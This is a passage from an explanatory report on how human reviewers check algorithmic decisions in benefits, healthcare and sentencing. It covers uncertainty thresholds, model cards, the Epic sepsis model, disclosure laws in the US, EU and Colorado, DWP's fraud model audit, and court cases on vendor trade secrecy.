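However, even people who are good at those cases can do worse if the display is misleading. On the distorted images with larger sets, people without AI were right 52% of the time, while the model's top answer was right for one image in ten. Seeing the model's top answers and their probabilities made people less accurate.

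### Withholding uncertain outputs

Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to show no prediction at all for images like these. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives a simple rule for doing this: show the output if its entropy is below a threshold, and otherwise pass the case to a clinician. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. For a yes/no question, it is:

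H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. Keller's probability of 61% gives an entropy of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.88, the city would withhold outputs with probabilities between about 30% and 70%, including Keller's, so her officer would start from the file instead of from "Possible overpayment".

This would create extra work, because 580 of the 2,000 claims in the calibration table fall in that range, including 360 below 50% that no officer currently reviews. The screen would also have to show that the model gave no output because its uncertainty was too high. Otherwise, an officer could easily mistake a missing flag for an all-clear.

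Withholding an algorithm's output can also remove useful help. On the hard distorted images with larger conformal sets, people did about as well without AI as with the set, and much better than with the top ten answers. On the hard images with smaller sets, removing the set would have lowered accuracy from 45% to 24%. A city would have to compare its officers' decisions with and without the output on the cases where it plans to withhold it.

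Cohen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI also decided the confident cases itself. Their rule accepted the AI's answer to a visual puzzle when its top probability was well above the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The whole gain came from preventing people from rejecting the AI's correct answers, since the share of AI errors corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. They did the calculation afterwards, using answers people gave when they could see the AI's predictions, so it doesn't test withholding those predictions.

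A rule like this would also let confident mistakes through without human review. The claimant with the redundancy payment, whose result had 99% confidence, would lose her housing supplement without any officer looking at her file.

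## Known limitations and subgroup performance: what developers disclose and whether it helps

Marta Keller's officer would be more likely to catch the wrong flag if someone had told her which claimants the software tends to get wrong. The developer's tests revealed the problem with four-weekly pay, but that finding has to get from the testers into the manual, then to the city, and then onto the officer's screen.

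A less careful developer could have missed this problem. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 flagged test claims come from people with four-weekly pay, and that 20% of those flags are correct, compared with 75% of the others. The overall figure is 72.8%, too close to 75% to raise suspicion. To find the problem, a tester would have to copy each claimant's pay cycle from the payslips in old investigation files and then split the results by cycle.

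If she does, whoever writes the manual could easily turn "flags are right 20% of the time for four-weekly pay" into "performance may vary for claimants with irregular income". An officer who read that sentence would think it didn't apply to Keller, whose income is regular. The manual goes to the team that bought the software, which may mention the limitation in a training course or just file the manual. The software couldn't show a warning on only the affected claims, because the tax feed omits the pay cycle.

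### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed a standard document called a *model card* in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. This short description accompanies a trained model and covers its intended uses, the uses it isn't suited to, the data behind it and its known weaknesses. It also reports performance by group and by combinations of groups, such as older women, because a model can do well on women overall and on older people overall but still do badly on older women.

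Developers often leave out of their documentation the information a reviewer would need most. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, studied model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. Limitations take more work to describe because developers have to run tests to find them, while they can describe the training from memory.

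Most of those models are free downloads, not products that a hospital or city buys. A closer comparison is a 2022 review by Lu, Callahan and colleagues of the documents that Epic, a large American vendor of hospital record software, supplied with 12 of its prediction models. A typical document covered about 39% of the items requested in published reporting guidelines.

Disclosure about general-purpose models has not clearly improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores the companies that build them, reported an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index had changed its criteria, which may explain part of the drop.

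### The Epic sepsis model

A complete and accurate document can also mislead its readers. One of Epic's models predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. The model repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Epic's fact sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

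In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that the researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, since clinicians learn nothing new from an alert at that point. At an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays.

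In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis differently from the researchers, using billing codes that he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A doctor could therefore trust the fact sheet's calculations but still misjudge what the model could do for her patients.

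Measured performance also depends on how scores are counted. The model produces many scores during a stay, and a researcher can either count each patient once, using the highest score, or count every score separately. Suppose a patient has ten low scores and then a high one shortly before sepsis begins. This is a success under the first method, but ten misleading scores and one good one under the second. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests of the original model with results from 0.47 to 0.83.

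Later research found that the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A hospital would want to know this before switching the model on, but the model was already in wide use when the findings came out.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trains this version on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address two of the main complaints about the first version, and the results are better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

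However, the same study found that staff received many alerts, that few of them were right, and that performance varied widely between institutions. When a condition is rare, most alerts can be wrong even if the model has a high AUROC. If 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and a model catches 40 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others, it raises 135 alerts, of which 95 are false. A nurse who knew only that the model had an excellent AUROC would probably expect most of its alerts to be right.

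Another 2026 paper, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, well below Epic's range. In *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models, which is a fair objection for hospitals that now use the second version. The pooled figure is also a poor guide to any one hospital, because chance explains almost none of the variation between studies. Both papers recommend that hospitals test the models on their own patients.

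### The American label and its repeal

From January 2025, a federal rule gave hospital staff a right to much of this information. To keep its federal certification, record software had to give users access to "source attributes" for the predictive tools its developer supplied. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support* counts 31 attributes in nine categories. They included the tool's funding, intended use, training data, known risks, measures of performance and a schedule for checking fairness.

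According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers could display the information directly, put it behind a click or link to it elsewhere. Because it didn't have to appear beside the alert, a nurse could have the right to see it but never do so. The rule also let selected users change or add attributes, so a hospital that had tested the sepsis model on its own patients could put its results next to Epic's.

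The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which issued the rule, published its final repeal on 28 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the effective date as 28 December. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the repeal also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole package, which also removes many other requirements.

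The office gave its reasons in the proposal, ASTP/ONC (2025). Software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. The office had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them, or that the rule had led any hospital to drop a bad algorithm. It had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that such benefits weren't appearing. The requirement also applied to vendors of certified record software but not to other companies with similar products.

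The point about clinicians is plausible. The argument from missing evidence is weaker, because the office proposed the removal less than a year after the duty began, and hospitals and vendors would normally keep records of who opened a label in private logs. The office also seems to have focused mainly on the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that most of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that the label's real audience was the hospital committees that choose and monitor these tools. A committee that reads the label once can change the threshold or reject the tool for every nurse in the hospital.

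After the repeal, hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some of these tools as medical devices, but many fall outside its review. Nonalgorithmic says that only the federal rule against discrimination still applies to those.

Hospitals and agencies can also learn about an algorithm's weaknesses from their own reviewers. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software hadn't. The software may have left some of those requests to clinicians only because its result was uncertain, so this share isn't clearly an error rate. But a reviewer who knew it could infer that a missing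 approval is weak evidence against a patient. The records became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### Duties in Europe and Colorado

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act would require developers of high-risk systems to disclose most of what Keller's officer lacks. The instructions for these systems must state the accuracy deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups and information that helps deployers interpret its output.

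"Where appropriate" gives developers considerable discretion, so a developer could report results by age and sex without considering pay cycles. The instructions also go to the deployer. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but neither that article nor Article 14 requires a particular warning to appear next to a particular case.

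None of this binds developers yet, because Article 13, like Article 14, has been postponed to December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law postponing the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. The rules for other high-risk systems start in 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

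Colorado went further and replaced its law. The 2024 Colorado AI Act would have required developers to tell deployers about foreseeable limitations and how they had tested for performance and discrimination. It was due to take effect in February 2026, later postponed to 30 June. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original will never take effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027.

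Colorado's new AI law still requires developers to inform deployers. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), developers' documents must cover intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use and monitoring. Developers must also tell deployers about material updates.

The main loss is the duty to look for problems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists the duty of care and risk assessments among the requirements that notices have replaced, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) confirms that the duty to conduct impact assessments is gone. A developer that has never broken down its results by pay cycle has little to report when it must disclose known limitations.

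According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the new law lets someone who receives an adverse decision get an explanation, correct wrong data and have a person review the result. If several claimants with four-weekly pay used these rights, a deployer might notice the pattern that the developer had missed.

### What the UK found about its advances model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) both develops and uses a model that looks for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Advances are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The model refers risky requests to staff, who approve or refuse them.

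DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff then refused the advance. On either measure, a figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
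| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 rests on very few people. Only 0.1% of the requests came from people aged 66 or over, who can usually get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit. The figures for ages 55–65 are more worrying. If half of the referrals in the comparison group were correct, only 29% would be correct for people aged 55–65, and they would be about four times as likely as people aged 35–44 to be referred by the model and then cleared by staff.

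DWP treats a disparity as a good sign if both measures show it in the same direction. On that basis, it was satisfied with the results for couples, people who had reported an illness, and people under 35. It considered the results for older people and non-UK nationals inconsistent and decided to retrain the model. It nevertheless concluded that concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment were minimal and that it could reasonably keep using the model in the meantime. Its reasons included human review of every referral, a median delay of one day for people whom staff approved, and a fraud detection rate about three times that of random checks.

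DWP's test is odd because a model can fail it even when every referral is correct. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 fraudulent requests in one and 200 in the other. A perfect model would refer exactly those requests, so it would refer the second group twice as often, which would count as inconsistent under the test. The result for non-UK nationals was also counted as inconsistent, although their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals.

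A bad result can also pass the test. The model referred couples slightly less often than single people, but its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. If half of its referrals of single people were correct, staff would have found no reason to refuse 88% of the couples it referred. DWP counted this as a good outcome because both ratios of couples to single people were below 1.

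The second measure also depends on the staff's decisions being right. If they wrongly refused more non-UK nationals, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to verify, the model's referrals would look more accurate than they were. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could analyse, because too few of the people referred had answered its questions on race, religion and other characteristics.

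DWP doesn't seem to give the findings to the staff who review requests in any form they could use. It doesn't show them a risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral, so a reviewer who knew the findings still couldn't tell when to apply them. Its assessment doesn't mention briefing reviewers on the disparities. DWP describes human review as the ultimate safeguard, but its remedy for the disparities is to retrain the model.

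### Experiments on telling people where a system fails

Reviewers can use a warning well if they can recognise the cases it applies to. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some of them received short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. These descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better. Explanations of individual outputs have rarely done both.

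*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which participants had to keep a changing system under control with an AI's support. Only some of them were warned about a specific weakness of the AI. Those who were warned did better, especially when the AI made mistakes, and the warning didn't reduce their trust in the AI once they had worked with it. This is evidence against the common worry that admitting a weakness will put people off a system that is usually right.

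Training can convey the same kind of information. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to search for groups of cases where people should rely on an AI more or less than they naturally would, describe each group in words, and teach it to users with examples. This helped people find traffic lights in degraded street images, but made no clear difference when they answered exam questions. One possible reason is that people can easily see that an image is blurry or dark, but find it much harder to tell what kind of exam question an AI will get wrong.

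An earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2019) supports this. People worked better with an AI when its errors consistently followed a simple rule. For example, "always wrong when pay is four-weekly" is such a rule, but "wrong somewhat more often for people aged 55 to 65" is not.

When a warning is attached to a case, like the message about the unusual apartment in the pricing experiments, reviewers do not have to remember a rule. But the deployer needs data that identifies which cases need a warning.

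These studies also can't show how a warning about a rare problem affects months of ordinary work. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 flags concern people with four-weekly pay. An officer who clears all 40 makes 32 right decisions, compared with 8 if she had followed the flags, so the warning leads to 24 more right decisions. But if it also makes her uneasy about the software in general, and she overturns a random 5% of the other 960 flags, she corrects 12 more wrong flags and overturns 36 right ones. That is a net loss of 24 right decisions, which cancels the warning's benefit.

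### From a group's error rate to one person's claim

Warnings are usually harder to use than the one in Keller's case, where the rule is clear, its cause is obvious, and a payslip resolves the question. Most subgroup figures are averages over people who differ in other ways, and a reviewer who tries to apply one to an individual runs into several problems.

Developers often report the *false-positive rate*, the share of innocent people whom the model flags, but a reviewer with a flagged case needs the share of flags that are wrong, which can be very different. Suppose a model flags 80% of fraudulent requests and 5% of honest ones in every age group. Suppose also that 100 in 1,000 requests from younger people are fraudulent, but only 20 in 1,000 from older people. The model flags 80 fraudulent and 45 honest requests from younger people, so 36% of those flags are wrong. For older people it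 flags 16 fraudulent and 49 honest requests, so 75% are wrong. A model card that listed only the model's two error rates would show no difference between the groups.

Even the right error rate often shouldn't change a reviewer's decision, as with the paper and online claims earlier. If 65% of a group's flags are correct, and wrongly following a flag is as bad as wrongly overriding one, she should follow them all unless she knows something more about a case. But a reviewer who hears that 35% of these flags are wrong may feel that she ought to override about that many. If she picks them at random, she will be right about 55% of the time, which is worse than if she had never heard the figure.

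People also belong to many groups. A 60-year-old foreign national who lives with a partner and has reported an illness might ask DWP for an advance. The table gives four different figures for how often referrals of people like this claimant are correct, from 0.24 to 0.97. Multiplying them would give 0.07, but that is valid only if the four effects are independent, and DWP hasn't measured combinations. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. If 12 of 40 flags in a group were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%.

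Some findings describe hospitals rather than individual patients. The sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients, but that doesn't necessarily mean its score is less reliable for a particular patient with cancer, because those hospitals may also differ in how they order tests or record symptoms. The finding can help a hospital decide whether to test the model locally, but it is much less useful to a nurse responding to an alert.

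Even an accurate figure can lead to unfair treatment. If DWP told its staff that referrals of people aged 16 to 24 were correct more often than average, an honest 20-year-old might have to produce better evidence than a 40-year-old in the same position, because of fraud by other people. The department warns that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so the figures don't show that any group is more likely to commit fraud. Age is a protected characteristic, and a reviewer who openly asked for better evidence because of someone's age could expose the department to a discrimination claim.

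Reviewers may not apply such adjustments evenly either. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Seeing the score tended to raise predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. These participants weren't trying to correct for known errors, so the result is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a vague instruction to take more care with one group could have unintended effects.

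Staff may also keep adjusting for a problem after it has been fixed. Suppose they learn in January that the model refers too many people over 55, and begin to give those people the benefit of the doubt. In March the developer fixes the fault by retraining the model. Unless somebody tells the staff, they will keep making the adjustment and approve more fraudulent requests from that age group than before.

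A developer can avoid some of this by looking for the cause of a group's error rate. Suppose the city's software did badly on hotel workers because hotels often pay every four weeks. The warning "Less reliable for hotel workers" would encourage officers to be lenient with anyone in a hotel uniform and wouldn't help Keller, who works in a warehouse. The developer could instead write, "Check the pay dates before you treat a high monthly total as extra income." This covers both Keller and the hotel workers, applies equally to a hotel worker with monthly pay, and shows the officer which document to open.

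## Vendor secrecy, contracts and screen design

Reviewers often can't see information they need, even though it exists, because the vendor keeps it secret, the deployer's contract gives no right to it, or the software stores it without displaying it. An officer told to check pay dates, for example, can't do so without access to the payslips. Courts have dealt mainly with secrecy, usually after a complaint from the person affected, so their rulings don't always help the official who has to decide.

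### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the tool that was also used in Glenn Rodríguez's parole case. All three bar charts in the report showed a high risk of reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

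Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, treated the software's weights and calculation as trade secrets, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see them. They could see 21 questions and answers about his record, including his 12 earlier arrests. But a defence expert testified that the judge didn't know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with, or even which state it came from. The two sides also disagreed about how the software used gender.

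Loomis argued that relying on the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), partly because he and the judge had the same copy of the risk assessment, whereas in an earlier case a judge had relied on information that the defendant never saw. Equal access may be a sensible test of fairness between judge and defendant, but it can be met even when neither has the weights used to calculate the score.

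The court did restrict how judges use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written cautions about the secret weights, possible racial disparities, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, and the fact that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals.

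The cautions are the same for every defendant, so they might make a judge more sceptical of all scores but can't help her tell a wrong score from a right one. One of the gaps also had little to do with secrecy, since Wisconsin could have tested COMPAS using only its own defendants' scores and later records.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, over her objection.

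### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with SAS software whose calculations even the district couldn't see. The software compared the test-score growth of each teacher's pupils with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) reports that SAS withheld its algorithms from both the teachers and the district. The district didn't verify the teachers' scores or hire anyone to do so. A principal who doubted a score therefore had no colleague who could check it.

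Teachers couldn't have checked their scores using only their own data, because each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. The district also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

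The court found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. It allowed their claim about unfair procedure to proceed and rejected their other claims. It didn't order SAS to disclose anything, because it thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The two sides then settled. The American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement* reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge the scores. This protects teachers but gives officials no new information. Still, it may lead to better decisions than a written caution would, because officials no longer have to decide how much weight to give a number they can't check.

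### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho used software to set yearly spending limits for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. One man's budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000. His lawyer told the US Senate that the state's attorneys called the system a trade secret when he asked how the state calculated budgets (Eppink, 2023).

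The final step turned out to be a short list of simple additions and subtractions that an official could have read in a minute. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs.

An early injunction forced the state to share documents like this one. The dispute then turned to a booklet of about 20 pages that assessors used to score each person's abilities and behaviour. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them. The state didn't allow the booklet at appeal hearings, so hearing officers had to judge whether an assessment was wrong without seeing the booklet. Assessors copied the scores by hand from page to page, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

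In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ruled that this ban violated due process. The judge ordered the state to draft a plan that would let participants see the parts they needed and present them to the hearing officer, so that both would have the information. But hearing officers could not change a budget themselves and could only send the case back to the staff member who had decided it.

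The judge also found the software unreliable. The state had started with 3,512 records, but errors and gaps left only 733 that it could use to build the tool. Staff increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered by hand. People probably asked for reconsideration mainly when their budgets looked too low, so 62% isn't an error rate for all budgets. After the state abolished reconsideration, its own staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15% of participants.

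The ruling took a long time to have much effect. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho noted that the state was still calculating budgets with the unconstitutional tool. For its replacement, Idaho chose an assessment whose publisher doesn't let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The state asked the court to keep the manual from them. One reason, according to the court, was that the publisher might end its contract with the state's assessment company.

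In 2023, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, quotes the judge as saying that withholding the manual throughout the process, including appeals, "defies logic". The court also pointed out that the publisher was selling the manual on its public website without requiring buyers to certify their qualifications. In 2024, twelve years after the lawsuit began, the court appointed a special master to help create a new system, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

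### The EU's ruling on a credit score

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The customer asked for this information, but Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

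The court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might satisfy the duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If it believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

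This ruling strongly favors the customer, but it doesn't give the phone company's staff any right to see how the score works. It also concerns automated decisions, and in 2023 the same court held that a credit score can count as one if the lender draws strongly on it. A claimant may therefore have a weaker right to an explanation if the reviewer investigates thoroughly than if the reviewer just follows the score.

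| Case | What was secret | Who couldn't see it | Result | Does the reviewer see more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Weights and calculation | Defendant and judge | Limits on use, written cautions | Only the cautions |
| Houston | Code and much of the data | Teachers and school district | No disclosure; a later settlement restricted dismissals | No |
| Idaho, 2016 | Scored booklet | Hearing officers; participants could view but not copy it | Participants may present the relevant parts on appeal | Yes, at the hearing |
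| Dun & Bradstreet | How the credit score worked | Customer | Clear explanation; regulator or court examines the secrets | Not directly |

### Arguments for secrecy, and some replies

Vendors have invested in their products and don't want competitors to copy them. The publisher of Idaho's first booklet said copying would cause it substantial economic loss. It also warned of "teaching to the test", since people who know the questions can prepare answers that suit them.

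Gaming is a bigger worry in fraud detection. Gilman cites a federal estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments during the pandemic. Criminal groups used stolen identities and bots to file claims in several states. A group that knew what triggered a flag could adjust thousands of claims to avoid it.

Agencies have also worried, as administrators in Allegheny County did, that their own staff would manipulate inputs. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which caseworkers altered the inputs to a decision tool because they saw no other way to regain control over their decisions. Staff can also misread what they see. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its strangest prediction.

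Copying and fraud are much stronger reasons to withhold information from the public than from a reviewer. Benefits officers already handle tax and medical records in confidence. How easily people can game a feature depends on where the data comes from. A claimant can leave out a change of address, but she can't easily change what her employer reports to the tax authority. The risk of misreading a display is a good reason to test it before use, but it doesn't justify hiding the calculation from auditors.

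Confidential inspection is one compromise. The Idaho judge suggested a protective order covering only the pages needed for a challenge, usually the scoring pages and worksheets. This works better for an appeal than for the cases an officer reviews each day. Houston's experience also shows that an inspector needs everything required to rerun the calculation, which may include other people's data.

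A vendor can also disclose the main factors without their weights. This would direct Marta Keller's officer to the income gap, but it wouldn't have shown Rodríguez how much the disputed answer mattered. A "what if" control on the vendor's server could show that while keeping the weights hidden.

Such a control can still reveal the weights of a simple model. Suppose the officer knows that the city's model is a weighted sum, and sees the probability fall from 61% to 17% when she sets Keller's income gap to zero. She can convert both percentages back into sums and divide the difference between them by 0.85, the size of the gap, to get the secret weight, about 2.4. If she sees only that the score falls from 13 to 4, she can still narrow the weight to between about 2.1 and 2.8. A vendor could reasonably ask the city to log these queries and limit their number.

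Some secrets may not be worth protecting, because a deployer doesn't need a secret model if a published, readable one is similarly accurate. Abrahamson cites a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

### What to ask for before signing

Trade secret law doesn't prevent vendors from showing their methods to customers who promise confidentiality, but deployers often don't secure the right to see them. Houston refused the teachers' requests partly because it didn't have the information. The National Health Law Program, an American legal advocacy group, says that states and private health plans commonly invoke trade secrets or similar protections when people ask about their decision systems.

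A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, particularly if a contractor is building the model, as one did for Rotterdam's welfare fraud system. Public bodies can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to help the public body explain individual results, including the key factors behind a result and which changes to the input would have led to a different one.

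The clauses are voluntary, and this one covers explanations to the people affected. A city that also wants its officers' screens to show the key factors should require this in the contract.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued purchasing guidance for federal agencies (memorandum M-25-22). It covers contract terms for continued testing and monitoring, transfer of knowledge from the vendor, and moving data and models elsewhere. These terms would help an agency investigate a suspicious pattern of scores, but the guidance doesn't bind state agencies or school districts, so it wouldn't apply to new contracts in Idaho or Houston.

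Keller's city would need more specific terms, such as these:

- Officers and appeal bodies may see the inputs, the main factors and the known failure conditions, under the confidentiality rules that already cover tax data.
- The vendor recalculates a corrected case within two working days at no extra charge.
- The city may test the software on its own settled claims and tell officers the results.
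- The city may give claimants and courts whatever they need for an appeal, including material that the vendor licenses from another publisher.

The second term addresses Houston's problem, and the fourth addresses Idaho's. Vendors may charge more for such terms, and a small city might have to buy jointly with others to get them at all.

### Allegheny workers react to new screens

Allegheny County's screeners saw only a score because the county chose to tell them little, not because of vendor secrecy. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues discussed ten ideas for a better display with 12 of the county's call screeners and supervisors, though not everyone saw every idea.

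The most popular idea let workers add or remove information and see how the score changed. All eight people who saw it expected it to help. They wanted to leave out dead relatives, whom the current procedure required them to include, and old records that no longer described a person. One supervisor mentioned a father who had been in jail ten years earlier and had since become a productive citizen.

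This control could also let a worker remove records until the score matched her own opinion. The workers recognised this problem and suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score, and requiring a written reason for each change.

Six of eight workers liked a display of the factors that the model had and hadn't considered. One supervisor said it would help justify a disagreement with the score. But workers wanted to know how much each factor affected the score and the circumstances it reflected. "Fourth referral", for example, could mean four separate incidents, or neighbours repeatedly reporting each other out of spite. A list of factors would therefore be more useful if each entry linked to the relevant records.

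Some workers thought that showing a score's uncertainty as a curve of possible scores would help in difficult cases, while others said they would ignore it or find it confusing. They preferred a notice explaining why a case was unusual, for instance because information was missing. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems whose score was low. The child had received services in another county, so the records were missing from the data. The office had to investigate despite the score.

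Six of nine workers saw some use in the outcomes of similar past cases. A supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Four of six wanted feedback on their own past decisions, but some workers feared that managers would use it against them.

The study shows what reviewers think is missing, but it didn't test whether any of the displays improved their decisions. The workers' requests for underlying records are more promising than their requests for weights, because a record can show that an input is wrong or irrelevant.

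### When access exists only on paper

A right to see records may be of little use in practice. Houston's teachers could look up some past test results, but only for pupils still at their school. They could not see the statewide results that the software used for comparison.

Time limits can have the same effect. Suppose Keller's officer has seven hours a day to review 35 claims, or 12 minutes for each. Reading the flag and the claim file takes eight minutes per claim, which leaves 140 minutes a day for further checks. If the payslips are in a separate system and it takes 15 minutes to log in, find the right employer and download them, she can check nine claims. She is allowed to read the payslips for the other 26 but doesn't have time. If a link on her screen opened the payslips in two minutes, she could check all 35 claims in 70 minutes.

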